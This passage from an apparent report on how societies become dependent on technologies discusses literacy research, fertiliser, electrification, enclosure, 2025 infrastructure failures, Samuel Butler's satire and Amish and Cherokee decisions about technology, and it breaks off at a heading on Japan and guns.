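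Socrates did not consider that writing for absent readers might teach people to anticipate questions. The study does not prove that writing has this effect, since good explainers may be more likely to learn to write. Still, among Vai readers, those with more practice in reading and writing were also more likely to include background in their explanations.

### Memory tests and brain scans

More recent research tests memory more directly. Smalle, Szmalec and colleagues compared 20 adults who could not read with 20 similar adults who could (*Literacy improves short-term serial recall of spoken verbal but not visuospatial items*). The readers were better at repeating spoken items in order immediately after hearing them, but not at remembering a sequence of positions. The two groups retained sequences about equally well over the longer term.

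Reyes-García, Pyhälä and colleagues (2016), in *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory*, tested 94 adults from the Baka of the Congo Basin, the Punan of Borneo and the Tsimane' of Bolivia, three peoples who hunt, gather and farm a little. People with and without schooling remembered about the same number of words, but those who had been to school tended to recall them in the order they had heard them, while the others grouped them by meaning. Schooling may have encouraged one way of remembering at the expense of the other.

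These comparisons share a weakness because, as Reyes-García and colleagues note, being illiterate today is not the same as living before literacy. A woman who never learned to read in a country full of readers has probably never trained as an epic singer either, so if she does worse than a reader on a memory test, that tells us little about what oral societies could do. *A Review about Functional Illiteracy* similarly contrasts illiterate people's weak scores on working memory tests with the ability of oral cultures to preserve their songs. It credits that ability to rote learning, though, which is hard to reconcile with what Parry and Lord recorded.

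Neuroscientists have looked for a different harm, which is that learning to read might weaken other abilities. People began to read too recently to have evolved a brain area for it, so reading must use areas that already do something else. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In readers, an area on the underside of the left half of the brain responded strongly to written words, and it responded less to faces than it did in non-readers from similar backgrounds.

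The loss was modest. The brain areas that responded most strongly to faces were unaffected, and reading also strengthened responses to other images and to speech. Most of the changes appeared even in people who had learned to read as adults. Later work casts doubt on whether there is a loss. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned people from completely illiterate to highly literate. They found that readers' brains responded to letters and faces in more similar ways, but reading did not shrink the response to faces or objects. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes a better test, in which researchers randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in reading or spoken language. The two groups changed differently, but there was no clear trade-off between responses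 to words and faces.

Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, spent six months teaching adults in two villages near Lucknow, in northern India, to read Hindi. The 21 learners in the final analysis could read, on average, fewer than one word from a short test at the start and about seven at the end. Over the same period, activity in parts of the brain that help to direct the eyes and attention became more closely linked to activity in the visual cortex. Nine people who had no lessons showed no such change. The groups were small. Because the comparison group had no other training, practice with any complicated symbols might have had the same effect.

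None of these experiments measured whether readers became worse at recognising people they know. A person may recognise faces as well as ever even if a patch of their brain responds less to them. Reading clearly changes the brain, but there is little sign that it weakens any other ability. The losses from literacy seem to be mostly crafts such as the singers', which disappear when nobody takes them up.

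### Accounts before literature

The oldest known writing comes from Uruk and dates to a little before 3200 BC. Almost nine-tenths of the earliest tablets are accounts, such as the records of barley and captives discussed earlier. Most of the rest are lists of words, which trainee scribes copied out. Poems and stories do not appear until about 2600 BC.

The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that writing grew out of an older way of counting. For thousands of years, people in the region used small clay tokens to stand for goods. Later, officials sealed sets of tokens inside hollow clay balls to prevent tampering, and pressed the tokens into the outside of each ball to show what it held. These marks made the tokens inside unnecessary, so a flat piece of marked clay could replace the ball. Many specialists accept this as the origin of the signs for numbers, but doubt that it explains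 most of the other signs. If she is right, each step solved a bookkeeping problem, and nobody set out to invent a way to write down speech.

The Sumerians of southern Mesopotamia told a different story. In the poem *Enmerkar and the Lord of Aratta*, the ruler of Uruk deliberately invents writing as an aid to memory, which is also what Theuth promised. His messenger cannot repeat a long message, so the ruler puts the words on clay. The tablets suggest instead that writing began with clerks trying to keep track of barley.

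In *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued that the main function of early writing was to help some people subject others, and that its use for science or pleasure was secondary. He drew this conclusion from an episode among the Nambikwara of Brazil, who had no writing. When he handed out paper and pencils, their leader drew wavy lines, then pretended to read from them a list of gifts that people were to exchange. The leader had understood that writing could add to his authority without knowing how it worked. Lévi-Strauss thought that compulsory schooling in the nineteenth century also served power, because once everyone could read, the state could insist that everyone knew the law.

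This fits Uruk, where officials used writing to keep count of taxes and captives. It fits other places less well:

- The Incas ruled millions of people with knotted cords and no script. Lévi-Strauss knew this and replied that empires without writing did not last, but that concedes that rulers could subject people without it.
- Some of the oldest surviving Greek texts in the alphabet are names and lines of verse scratched on cups and jugs. They have nothing to do with taxes.
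- Vai men wrote mostly to relatives and business partners, and no government had asked them to. The Cherokee syllabary of the 1820s did not come from a government office either.
- Derrida, in *Of Grammatology* (1967), objected that on Lévi-Strauss's own evidence the Nambikwara had hierarchy and violence before he handed out any paper.

Written records can also restrain the powerful. A creditor cannot easily double a debt recorded on a clay tablet that both sides have seen, provided somebody reads it to the debtor honestly. Lévi-Strauss was probably right that the powerful were the first to want writing in Mesopotamia, but the example of the Vai suggests that ordinary people may want it too.

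### The Druids and the Greek palaces

Julius Caesar writes in *The Gallic War* that the Druids, the priests and judges of Gaul, thought it wrong to write down their doctrines, although the Gauls used Greek letters for most other business, including accounts. The Druids taught the doctrines in a great many verses, which some pupils spent twenty years learning. Caesar guesses that the Druids did not want their teaching to spread among the common people, and did not want pupils to rely on writing and neglect their memories.

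Caesar was conquering the people he described, and Greek ideas about memory may have influenced his guess at the Druids' reasons. But if he is right about the practice, their refusal to write down their verses was well informed. They could see how writing helped merchants, and they kept it out of the one activity where they thought it would do harm. It was also an elite's decision, made without the farmers who might have liked to read the verses but couldn't spend twenty years learning them. Roman emperors later suppressed the Druids, and the verses were lost.

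Greece lost writing for a time. Between about 1400 and 1200 BC, clerks in the palaces of Crete and mainland Greece kept accounts in a script now called Linear B. They recorded sheep, wool, bronze, rations and offerings to the gods. As far as anyone knows, they never used it for a poem or a letter. At Pylos, one of the main palaces, a few dozen people seem to have written all the surviving tablets. Around 1200 BC the palaces burned, for reasons historians still debate, and within a few generations nobody on the mainland could write. Greeks borrowed an alphabet from the Phoenicians about four centuries later.

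Writing disappeared because only the palaces used it and the palaces were gone, not because anyone chose to give it up. Life became poorer in many ways and the population seems to have fallen, but the fires and upheavals that destroyed the palaces could explain both, even without the loss of writing. People went on sowing barley, herding sheep and singing. The tradition behind Homer's poems developed largely in the centuries when hardly anyone in Greece could write.

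### From scribes to schoolchildren

For most of the history of writing, very few people could read. The historian William Harris, in *Ancient Literacy* (1989), argued that even in the Roman Empire literacy was unlikely to have been much above 10 or 15 per cent. But people depended on writing long before most of them could read or write. A farmer in Babylonia might owe barley because of a tablet he could not read, and when he wanted to send a letter he had to find a scribe.

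England's history shows how literacy changed and how far people chose that change. Couples who married in England and Wales had to sign the register or make a mark. The government began to collect national figures on these signatures and marks in the late 1830s, and they give a rough measure of literacy.

| Year of marriage | Men who signed | Women who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 67% | 51% |
| 1871 | 81% | 73% |
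| 1900 | 97% | 97% |

No national law required children to attend school until 1880, and most of those who married in 1871 had been children in the 1850s or earlier. By then most parents had arranged for their children to learn, usually at schools that charged a few pence a week and often had help from a church or the government. They had good reason to, since a child who could read and write might get better work, follow the Bible and write home when she moved away. After 1840, a letter cost only a penny to send.

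Schooling became compulsory in stages. An act of 1870 set up local school boards wherever there were too few school places, and let them require attendance. From 1880, every child between five and ten had to go to school. Most elementary schools became free in 1891, and an act of 1918 raised the leaving age to 14. Many of the children the law brought in came from families that needed their wages. Magistrates could fine parents who kept a child at home, but in the early 1890s only about 82 per cent of the children who should have been in school attended.

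Compulsory schooling was a collective decision, unlike the adoption of farming or the formation of the first states. But only about a third of men in England and Wales, and no women, could vote for the Parliament that passed the 1880 act. The act bound five-year-olds most closely, and they could not consent to learning to read or refuse in any way that adults would take seriously.

Children could hardly have made the decision themselves. A girl who had no lessons until she was old enough to decide would have lost years of practice and most of her chances of a good job. Whether a parent sent her to school or kept her at home, an adult was choosing for her. Like Thamus, Parliament judged writing on behalf of people it had not asked, though it came to the opposite conclusion.

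Almost everyone who can read is glad of it, but reading helped to form the minds they judge with, just as practice did for the pianist whose parents made her play. Adults who learn late give better evidence, because they know from experience what life without reading is like. The villagers near Lucknow also volunteered for the study and gave informed consent, but they lived in a country where other people's reading had already put those who couldn't read at a disadvantage. The Vai come closer to a free choice, because no traditional job required their script and people who could not read could still send letters through someone who could. About a fifth of them learned it. We can't conclude that the rest preferred not to, since learning also required spare time and a willing teacher, and most of those who learned were men.

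### Living under written records

At first, mostly clerks and rulers made the decisions about writing. Later, parents, churches and parliaments did. They decided to record a debt, teach a child or open a school. It is much less clear that anyone decided to make property, law, medicine and science all depend on written records. That dependence seems to have developed without a plan, one office and one document at a time.

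People who took up literacy knew far more about what they were doing than the first farmers did. Plato had set out the main objections when much of Greek life was still oral, and English parents could compare readers with non-readers in their own street. Refusing was also easier for a long time. Until the 1870s most English families could ignore schools, and the main loss was to their children's prospects. But nobody could refuse the written record itself. A labourer who could not read still had to obey printed laws and pay a rent recorded in somebody else's book, which he could not check for mistakes. For him, learning to read was partly a way to gain some control over a system that already governed his life.

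An individual can hardly go back, because a fluent reader cannot help reading a word she sees in her own language. A society can lose writing and survive, as Greece did, but at that time a few dozen clerks at a palace did all the writing and nearly everyone else grew food. Lock-in came later, and it differs from the population ratchet because most of a farming people would starve without their crops, whereas if everyone lost the ability to read and write overnight, the wheat would keep growing and farmers would still know how to harvest it.

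Without writing, institutions would fail first. Banks could not establish who owned what, courts could not consult the law, and nurses could not check patients' doses. In Greece in 1200 BC, most of the damage might have been limited to the institutions that kept the records. Today most people buy their food from strangers, who rely on orders, labels and invoices to grow, pack and deliver it, so people would go hungry once the shops were empty.

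## Reliance on industrial supply chains

The strangers who keep shops stocked each do a small part of the work, and hardly any of them could supply even a pencil alone.

### A pencil and a toaster

In *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read (1958), who founded an American free-market think tank, has a pencil describe how it was made. Its cedar comes from northern California and Oregon, its graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and the pumice in its eraser from Italy. Read also counts among its makers the people who made the loggers' saws and grew their coffee. He concludes that millions of people help to make a pencil and that no single person knows how to make one. Hardly any of them work because they want pencils. The graphite miner, for example, works for wages and may never have seen a pencil. Read finds no "master mind" directing them all.

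Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, bought a toaster for £3.94, took it apart and tried to make another himself from raw materials. According to the Victoria and Albert Museum's *The Toaster Project*, he collected mica in the mountains of western Scotland and water containing dissolved copper on the Isle of Anglesey, and built a smelting furnace from hairdryers and a chimney pot. He used only five materials, whereas a basic toaster contains about a hundred, according to the design magazine Dezeen. The Independent's *How to make a toaster* adds that the work took nine months and 2,000 miles of travel, and destroyed three microwaves. He spent £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price, without counting his own labour. When he plugged the toaster into the mains, the heating element melted within seconds.

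Even this attempt relied on industry, since he did not make the hairdryers or the microwaves. This reliance is not quite deskilling, because no individual ever knew how to make a modern pencil from start to finish, the way a South Slavic singer once knew how to compose a whole epic. Not knowing how to make a product becomes dangerous only when people cannot do without it, and they can do without toasters because they can toast bread over a fire.

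### Food from factories

Plants need nitrogen, but they cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78 per cent of the air. For most of history, farmers relied on nitrogen already in the soil, on manure, and on crops such as peas and clover, whose roots house bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen. Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process, and factories still use it to make nearly all synthetic nitrogen fertiliser.

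*World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (Our World in Data, 2026) gives the latest estimate of how many people this feeds, about 3.9 billion in 2023, or 48 per cent of humanity. It takes the share from a chart published in 2008, which rises from zero in 1900 to 44 per cent in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. It assumes that the share has not changed since then and multiplies it by the world's population, so any increase in the number of people fed after 2008 reflects only population growth. Two other estimates are close to this. The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil put the share at about 40 per cent around 2000, and Rosa and Gabrielli estimated 3.8 billion people for 2019.

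The chart comes from Erisman and colleagues (2008), who also estimated that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 a century later. At 1908 output, the same land would support only 44 per cent as many people (1.9 ÷ 4.3). But better seed, irrigation and machinery also raised harvests, and Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) warns that their effects are hard to separate from that of nitrogen. Rich countries also feed much of their grain to animals or turn it into fuel, so they could lose part of the harvest without anyone starving. "Between 40 and 50 per cent" is a reasonable summary, but not a forecast of deaths.

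Older methods could replace only some of this nitrogen. *Upper limits to sustainable organic wheat yields* calculates that fodder legumes such as clover would need about 500 million hectares, a third of the world's arable land, to replace the 83 million tonnes of mineral nitrogen that farmers used in 2000. This assumes that the legumes supply 165 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Manure cannot make up the shortfall either, because it only recycles nitrogen that animals have eaten, much of which now comes from synthetic fertiliser.

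There is more room for savings in how farmers use the nitrogen fertilizer they buy. *Self-fertilizing crops* puts current use at about 115 million tons a year and estimates that harvested crops take up only about 35 per cent of it. The world could probably use much less synthetic nitrogen but not give it up entirely.

### The ratchet in one lifetime

Dependence on synthetic nitrogen is the population ratchet again, on an industrial scale. In 1900, the world had about 1.6 billion people, and nobody's food depended on synthetic nitrogen. Eight billion people cannot all go back to the farming of 1900, just as a crowded valley of farmers could not go back to wild food. The first ratchet probably took many generations in most places, but someone born in 1900 could have lived through most of the industrial one.

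In 2021 Sri Lanka's government tried to end the country's reliance on synthetic fertiliser by banning imports, partly to save foreign currency. The next main rice harvest was roughly a third smaller. The government lifted the ban within the year. Farmers had almost no time to prepare, so a slower change might have gone much better.

Falling birth rates could reduce dependence on fertiliser, a way out that did not exist in the Neolithic. Lenton and Scheffer describe how parents in richer countries came to have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Britain took nearly a century to go from more than six births per woman to fewer than three, but many countries have since done it in under 25 years. If the world's population eventually shrinks, people could use less fertiliser without anyone going hungry, though this would take generations.

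Farmers might also be able to keep using fertiliser without relying on the present supply chain. Tonelli, Rosa and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-competitive decentralized ammonia fertilizer production can increase food security*, note that relying on large central plants exposes farmers to fuel prices and long-distance transport. They examine whether farms could make their own ammonia with solar power or electricity from the grid. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* reports their conclusion that decentralised production in small plants running on renewable energy could supply most nitrogen fertiliser by the end of the decade. Farmers who made ammonia with solar power would no longer need a distant ammonia plant, but they would still depend on solar panel manufacturers.

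### Who chose fertiliser?

The people behind this dependence knew much more than the first farmers did. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that wheat-eating countries were heading for a shortage, and that Chile's deposits of natural nitrate would not last. He urged chemists to find a way to take nitrogen from the air, and Haber succeeded ten years later. Unlike the first farmers, Crookes was thinking about how whole nations would eat. But he wanted to feed a population that was going to grow anyway, and was not asking whether it should grow so large that it could never do without the factories.

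Governments then paid for much of the early capacity, because ammonia is also a raw material for explosives. Erisman and his colleagues link the process to 100 to 150 million deaths in twentieth-century armed conflicts. Germany expanded its ammonia production during the First World War, and the United States built plants during the Second. After each war, the factories produced fertiliser for sale.

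Farmers tried a few sacks of fertiliser, saw the wheat grow thicker and bought more the next year. They could refuse, but a farmer who refused harvested less than his neighbours and had to sell at a price their larger harvests had pushed down.

### Kahn's railway

In a 1966 article, the economist Alfred Kahn used the phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" for large outcomes that result from many small choices. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell University. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the trains were the only reliable way to reach the town in all seasons and weather, but they were slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, bus or plane whenever they could. The railway could not cover its costs and ended the service in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters.

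Each traveller had decided only how to make the next trip, but the railway had to decide whether to run trains at all. Every trip by car slightly weakened the case for running them, though no traveller had reason to consider this, because one more ticket would not have saved the trains.

An example with invented numbers shows how the service could close even though it was worth more to residents than it cost to run. Suppose the trains cost $150,000 a year to run, and 10,000 residents each spend $10 a year on tickets, mostly when it snows. The railway takes in $100,000 and closes the line. But if each resident would have paid $20 a year to be sure of having a train when the roads were blocked, the service was worth $200,000 to them. The railway could not collect the other $10 from each resident because it could charge only for journeys, not for keeping the train available.

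Kahn suggested a test along these lines. Each resident should ask how much he would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If that is more than he actually spent, the market failed to that extent, provided the pledges would have covered the cost of the trains. Kahn put the question only to himself and found that he would have pledged more. His answer shows the hypothetical consent of just one resident, and even willing residents might have held back in the hope that others would pay. Futility Closet describes the loss of the trains as a result that nobody preferred. Kahn's more cautious general claim was that if a hundred customers each make a small choice, they would not necessarily have voted for the combined result.

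Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* applies the idea to cars. It describes a visitor from space who offers people a 200-horsepower machine that will also bring 40,000 deaths a year, global warming, decaying city centres and long commutes. People might have refused that offer. Instead they bought cars one at a time, and train service got worse as passengers left, which gave others more reason to drive.

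This offer lists the drawbacks in detail and hardly mentions the benefits, such as an ambulance that arrives in time. A fair version might have tempted a majority. It is even harder to say what people lost to fertiliser that they would have made sacrifices to keep, and anyone offering it would have to mention that it would feed about four billion people.

### Farmers who organised to get electricity

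Some people have worked hard to become dependent. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity but only about one farm in ten did, because private companies saw little profit in stringing miles of wire to reach a few houses. In *The Path to Power* (1982), Robert Caro describes life without electricity in the hills of central Texas. He cites a federal study which found that an average farm family used almost 300 tons of water a year. Without an electric pump, someone, usually the farmer's wife, had to draw it from the well and carry it to the house.

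In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to cooperatives that farmers formed themselves. Organisers went from farm to farm collecting a membership fee, typically five dollars, and had to sign up enough households along each line to repay the loan. Each member had one vote in board elections. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten American farms had electricity.

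The farmers had, in effect, made the kind of pledge that might have saved Kahn's trains. They had seen electric light in town, so they knew roughly what they were buying, and a family that didn't want to pay the five dollars could keep using lamps. But they were choosing light and running water, not dependence on them. Once a farmer had bought a milking machine and a herd too large to milk by hand, a power cut could ruin him. That dependence developed gradually, without a decision to accept it, and his children grew up with it.

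### Commoners who lost their land

In much of England, villagers had long been able to graze a cow or gather firewood on common land. Between about 1750 and 1850, Parliament passed some 4,000 acts of enclosure, which turned open fields and commons into separate private holdings. Parliament normally expected the owners of at least three-quarters of the land, measured by value, to agree, so one great landowner could outvote a village. Cottagers who used the common by custom, without a legal right, usually got nothing in exchange.

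Enclosure was thus a collective decision, but most of the people bound by it had no vote. Some of its supporters openly wanted to make the poor more dependent. In a 1794 report on Shropshire for the Board of Agriculture, John Bishton wrote approvingly that after enclosure labourers would work every day of the year and send their children out to work early.

Historians disagree about how many people enclosure pushed into wage labour. Karl Marx thought it created a class with nothing to sell but its work, and J. L. and Barbara Hammond, in *The Village Labourer* (1911), described it as a disaster for the rural poor. J. D. Chambers replied in 1953 that enclosed villages generally did not lose population, because the new farms needed plenty of labour, and that the factories' workers came from population growth.

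In *Commoners* (1993), Jeanette Neeson returned to a view closer to the Hammonds'. She showed how much ordinary families in Northamptonshire had gained from the commons and how stubbornly they resisted losing them. In 2001, Leigh Shaw-Taylor argued that few labourers still had rights to graze a cow by the time of the parliamentary acts, so most already depended on wages.

Some of these findings are compatible. A family could stay in its village, as Chambers found, and still need more wages to buy the milk and fuel it used to get from the common. Enclosure probably did not create the English working class by itself. But a labourer who lost his cow through enclosure had not agreed to need an employer, and his neighbour's larger harvest did not change that.

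### Two failures in 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Spain's government said the grid had lost 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60 per cent of national demand, in five seconds. Trains stopped with about 35,000 passengers aboard, card payments failed and many people could not use their phones. Hospitals switched to generators. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, engineers took roughly 12 hours to restore the transmission grid in Portugal and 16 hours in Spain.

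Most people got through the day with cash, battery radios and the food they had at home. These are also industrial products, and they run out. News reports linked several deaths to the blackout, including some from the fumes of a home generator. Because the blackout lasted only 16 hours, it gives little idea of how households would manage for a month.

The other failure lasted longer but did less harm to daily life. At the start of September 2025 the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack. Its factories, which normally made about a thousand cars a day in Britain, produced nothing for about five weeks and then restarted in stages. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Drivers could keep their old cars for another month, but a small firm that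 made parts only for Jaguar Land Rover could not easily find another customer, and its workers had no say in which software the carmaker's factories ran on.

### Samuel Butler's warning

In 1863, before there were electric grids, the English writer Samuel Butler worried about this kind of dependence. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he argued that machines were developing faster than any animal or plant, and that people would end up living beside them much as horses and dogs live beside people, well fed but not in charge. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and wrote that any objection that this was impossible would prove that "the mischief is already done". In this report's terms, he was saying that people discover lock-in when they consider leaving and find that they can't.

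He expanded the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which describes a country whose people destroyed all the machines invented in the previous 271 years after reading a learned treatise against them. The treatise argues that human bondage to machines will arrive quietly, because people's wishes will never clash with it. Each improvement helps whoever adopts it, and anyone who doesn't improve his machines falls behind his competitors. The treatise also contains a version of the population ratchet, 36 years before Haber made his ammonia. People who relied on steam power had multiplied, so suddenly taking it away would leave them worse off than before they had it, as though the population had doubled with no more food.

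Butler was writing satire, and he had a second Erewhonian author reply that machines are only extra limbs outside the body. Like Harari's wheat, Butler's machines have no aims, and his argument about dependence does not require any, because useful inventions, competition and a growing population are enough to create it. In the novel, the Erewhonians gave up their machines by a public decision, but they fought a civil war over it that killed half the population.

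### What people get in return

Read would have agreed with Butler that nobody planned any of this, but he thought the lack of a plan was a reason for confidence. If free people can make a pencil without anyone in charge, he argued, governments should leave them alone to make everything else the same way. Adam Smith had described the gains from dividing work in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Ten men who divided the work of making pins could produce 48,000 in a day, or 4,800 each, which made each of them at least 240 times as productive as an untrained man working alone, who could hardly have made 20.

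Thwaites drew a more mixed lesson. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* describes his work as a reaction to the idea that self-sufficiency is possible or even desirable. A project statement published by Ohio State University credits modern capitalism with "amazing efficiencies" but questions where it is heading.

Specialisation can also make people safer. A single hailstorm can leave a family hungry if it lives on its own field, while a family that buys bread can eat wheat from another county or continent. When one supplier fails, prices rise, which gives other suppliers a reason to step in, and governments can help where markets respond slowly. In 2025 the British government offered to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion to Jaguar Land Rover so that its suppliers would survive.

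This reply has much in its favour, but it supports Read's advice to governments less well than he thought. He lists lighthouse keepers among the people who help make a pencil, but in 1958 a federal agency, the Coast Guard, ran the United States' lighthouses. The Texas farmers needed federal loans before anyone would build them a power line.

Repairing a failed system also depends on other systems that still work. Spanish engineers restarted their grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, which had kept most of their own power. If ammonia plants around the world stopped for a whole growing season, farmers would have no comparable outside source of fertiliser.

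## Communities that decided together about a technology

Some communities have considered a technology and decided together what to do about it. The Old Order Amish do this regularly. The Cherokee Nation began to print its laws in a new script in the 1820s, and Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980. Japan is also a popular example, because some people believe the whole country gave up guns in the seventeenth century.

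### How an Amish district decides

The Amish are a Christian group descended from the Swiss Anabaptists, who baptised only people old enough to choose it. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts about 421,200 Amish in North America, in 3,285 church districts of 20 to 40 households each. The Old Order Amish don't own cars or televisions, but they readily buy gas grills and shop tools.

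Each Amish district has an Ordnung, a set of mostly unwritten rules about dress, work and technology. According to *You hold the whole world in your hand* (Nolt, 2015), members review the rules twice a year, before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. No national body can overrule a district, though its members pay attention to what neighbouring districts think.

Among the Amish, a new device usually comes into use before there is a rule about it. A member tries it in his workshop, and the neighbours discuss it. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, leaders may allow it for a while, or wait to see how it affects another district. Months or years later, the district may accept the device, limit its use or ask members to give it up. The bishop cannot make this decision for them, but he controls what is raised at the meeting, so he can delay a change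 or quietly ignore it.

The Amish make most of their decisions in conversation, and their meetings mainly reaffirm old customs. An Amish speaker quoted in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference* described change as an informal, bottom-up process. He also said that his people worry about slippery slopes and "the point of no return", in other words, lock-in.

This worry helps explain why most districts refuse electricity from the public grid, although they do not object to electricity itself. Nolt says that a family with sockets in every room would be showing that it was ready to plug in anything. The Amish prefer to decide first whether a device is worth having and then find a way to power it, such as batteries for a clock or propane for a refrigerator. Deciding on each device separately makes drift less likely.

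### The telephone in Lancaster County

Telephones reached rural Pennsylvania around 1900. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) describes how companies in Lancaster County promoted them to farmers as a way to check market prices and call for help. Some Amish families had them installed at home, on party lines that several farms shared.

Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order man's account of a quarrel that began on the telephone. Two women were gossiping about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones that way, they had better not have them. The households disconnected their service in 1910. Families later put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes, where they could make necessary calls but were unlikely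 to stand and chat all evening.

By then these families had used telephones long enough to know what they were giving up and what trouble the telephones caused. They could still give them up without much hardship. Few groups have known so much about a technology while still free to refuse it.

But about a fifth of the members left the church in the division of 1910. The Old Order Amish remember the telephone as a main cause, while the church that the leavers founded says the quarrel was more about how strictly to shun expelled members. Either way, the people most open to new technology could no longer vote on it. According to a history published by MAP Ministry, their departure helped to unite the rest behind stricter rules.

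The Old Order Mennonites lived nearby and shared many of the same beliefs, but they reached a different decision. Their bishop had preached against owning telephones, but in 1907 an elderly and very conservative deacon begged him not to split the church. The bishop gave way, and the new rule allowed telephones for ordinary members but not for the clergy.

Mobile phones are harder to decide about because people can hide them. Nolt reports that an Amish businessman argued in a 2014 talk to young people that people choose badly alone and need each other's judgement. A phone with internet access makes their choices private, so nobody else can help them choose.

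Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes an Amish settlement that sent out roughly 100 construction crews a day. Some ministers wanted members to give up their mobile phones, but the crews needed to make calls. The compromise was a "black-box phone", a desk telephone that connects to the mobile network and runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It cannot send texts, it is awkward to carry, and everyone nearby can hear the call.

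Ems also met many people who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it. She thinks this shows that members have some freedom to adapt the rules to their work. It may also show that a group has less control over a device that fits in a pocket than over one wired to the house.

### Baptism and the cost of leaving

Locke thought majority rule requires people to have agreed to join the community, and the Amish make that agreement publicly at baptism. Children are not members of the church. In their late teens or early twenties, after being taught the rules, they may ask to be baptized, and they then promise before the congregation to obey the church for life.

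The promise covers rules that do not exist yet. A woman baptised in 1985 could not have known that her district would one day discuss smartphones, so she agreed to a way of making decisions, not to each result. That is still much closer to consent than anything the descendants of early farmers had a chance to give.

It is unclear how freely a person raised Amish consents to the community's rules. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to high school. Three fathers had each been fined $5 for keeping a child of 14 or 15 out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children had testified. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut and should have a chance to say so. Justice Byron White sided with the parents but thought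 the question was close, since the state has an interest in preparing children for lives they might later choose.

Someone who declines baptism does not face church discipline, but members may vote to excommunicate a woman who joins and later leaves. Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline* says that members are not allowed to eat at the same table with her or accept a ride from her, and that she may remain estranged from her family for life. She can return if she confesses and changes her ways.

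The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that about 85 per cent of people born Amish stay. That figure alone doesn't show whether they stay because they are content or because they feel they have nowhere to go. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6 per cent leave the most traditional groups, compared with about half of the children in the most progressive ones. Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who studies the Amish, suggested that the outside world seems more distant and intimidating to the traditional groups. If he is right, some members of those groups stay because leaving is hard.

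However, there is evidence that more contact with outsiders does not always lead more people to leave. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, studied a settlement in northeast Ohio where most men had come to work for wages. The share of adult children who left the church fell from about 30 per cent of those born around 1928 to about 5 per cent of those born around 1967. Anderson adds that people who leave tend to stay close to Amish communities, so they are not in the position of Hume's man aboard the ship. I would count baptism as real consent, though a young person with eight years of schooling is much better prepared to join the church than to decline.

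### Sequoyah's syllabary

The Cherokee silversmith Sequoyah could not read English, but he had seen how useful writing was to people who could. By about 1821 he had finished a script for Cherokee, with a character for each syllable. According to one story, leaders who doubted him dictated messages to him while his young daughter was out of earshot, and she then read them correctly.

Cherokee speakers could learn the script in a few weeks, and they taught one another at home, much as the Vai did. A federal census in 1835 suggests that roughly half of households had a reader of Cherokee and that far fewer people read English. Some popular accounts put Cherokee literacy higher, saying that nearly the whole nation could read within a few years.

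Many people were already using Sequoyah's script when the Cherokee council honoured him with a silver medal in 1824. Over the next few years the council had laws translated and paid for a printing press, and the *Cherokee Phoenix*, a newspaper in Cherokee and English, first appeared in 1828. Nobody voted on whether Cherokees should read, but the council decided that the nation would print in Sequoyah's script rather than the version of the Roman alphabet that some missionaries had preferred.

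It made this decision under heavy pressure. Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land, and federal officials urged them to live and govern themselves more like white Americans. Printed laws, and a written constitution in 1827, helped leaders argue that the Cherokees were a nation with a government and a right to stay. But people also used the script for private letters and for medical and religious texts they did not want officials to see, so outside pressure cannot explain all of the script's appeal.

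The Cherokee constitution gave the vote to free men and excluded women and most people of African descent, many of whom Cherokees held as slaves. The nation also lost its land despite its literacy. The Georgia militia seized the printing press in 1835, and in 1838 the United States army began to force the Cherokees west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

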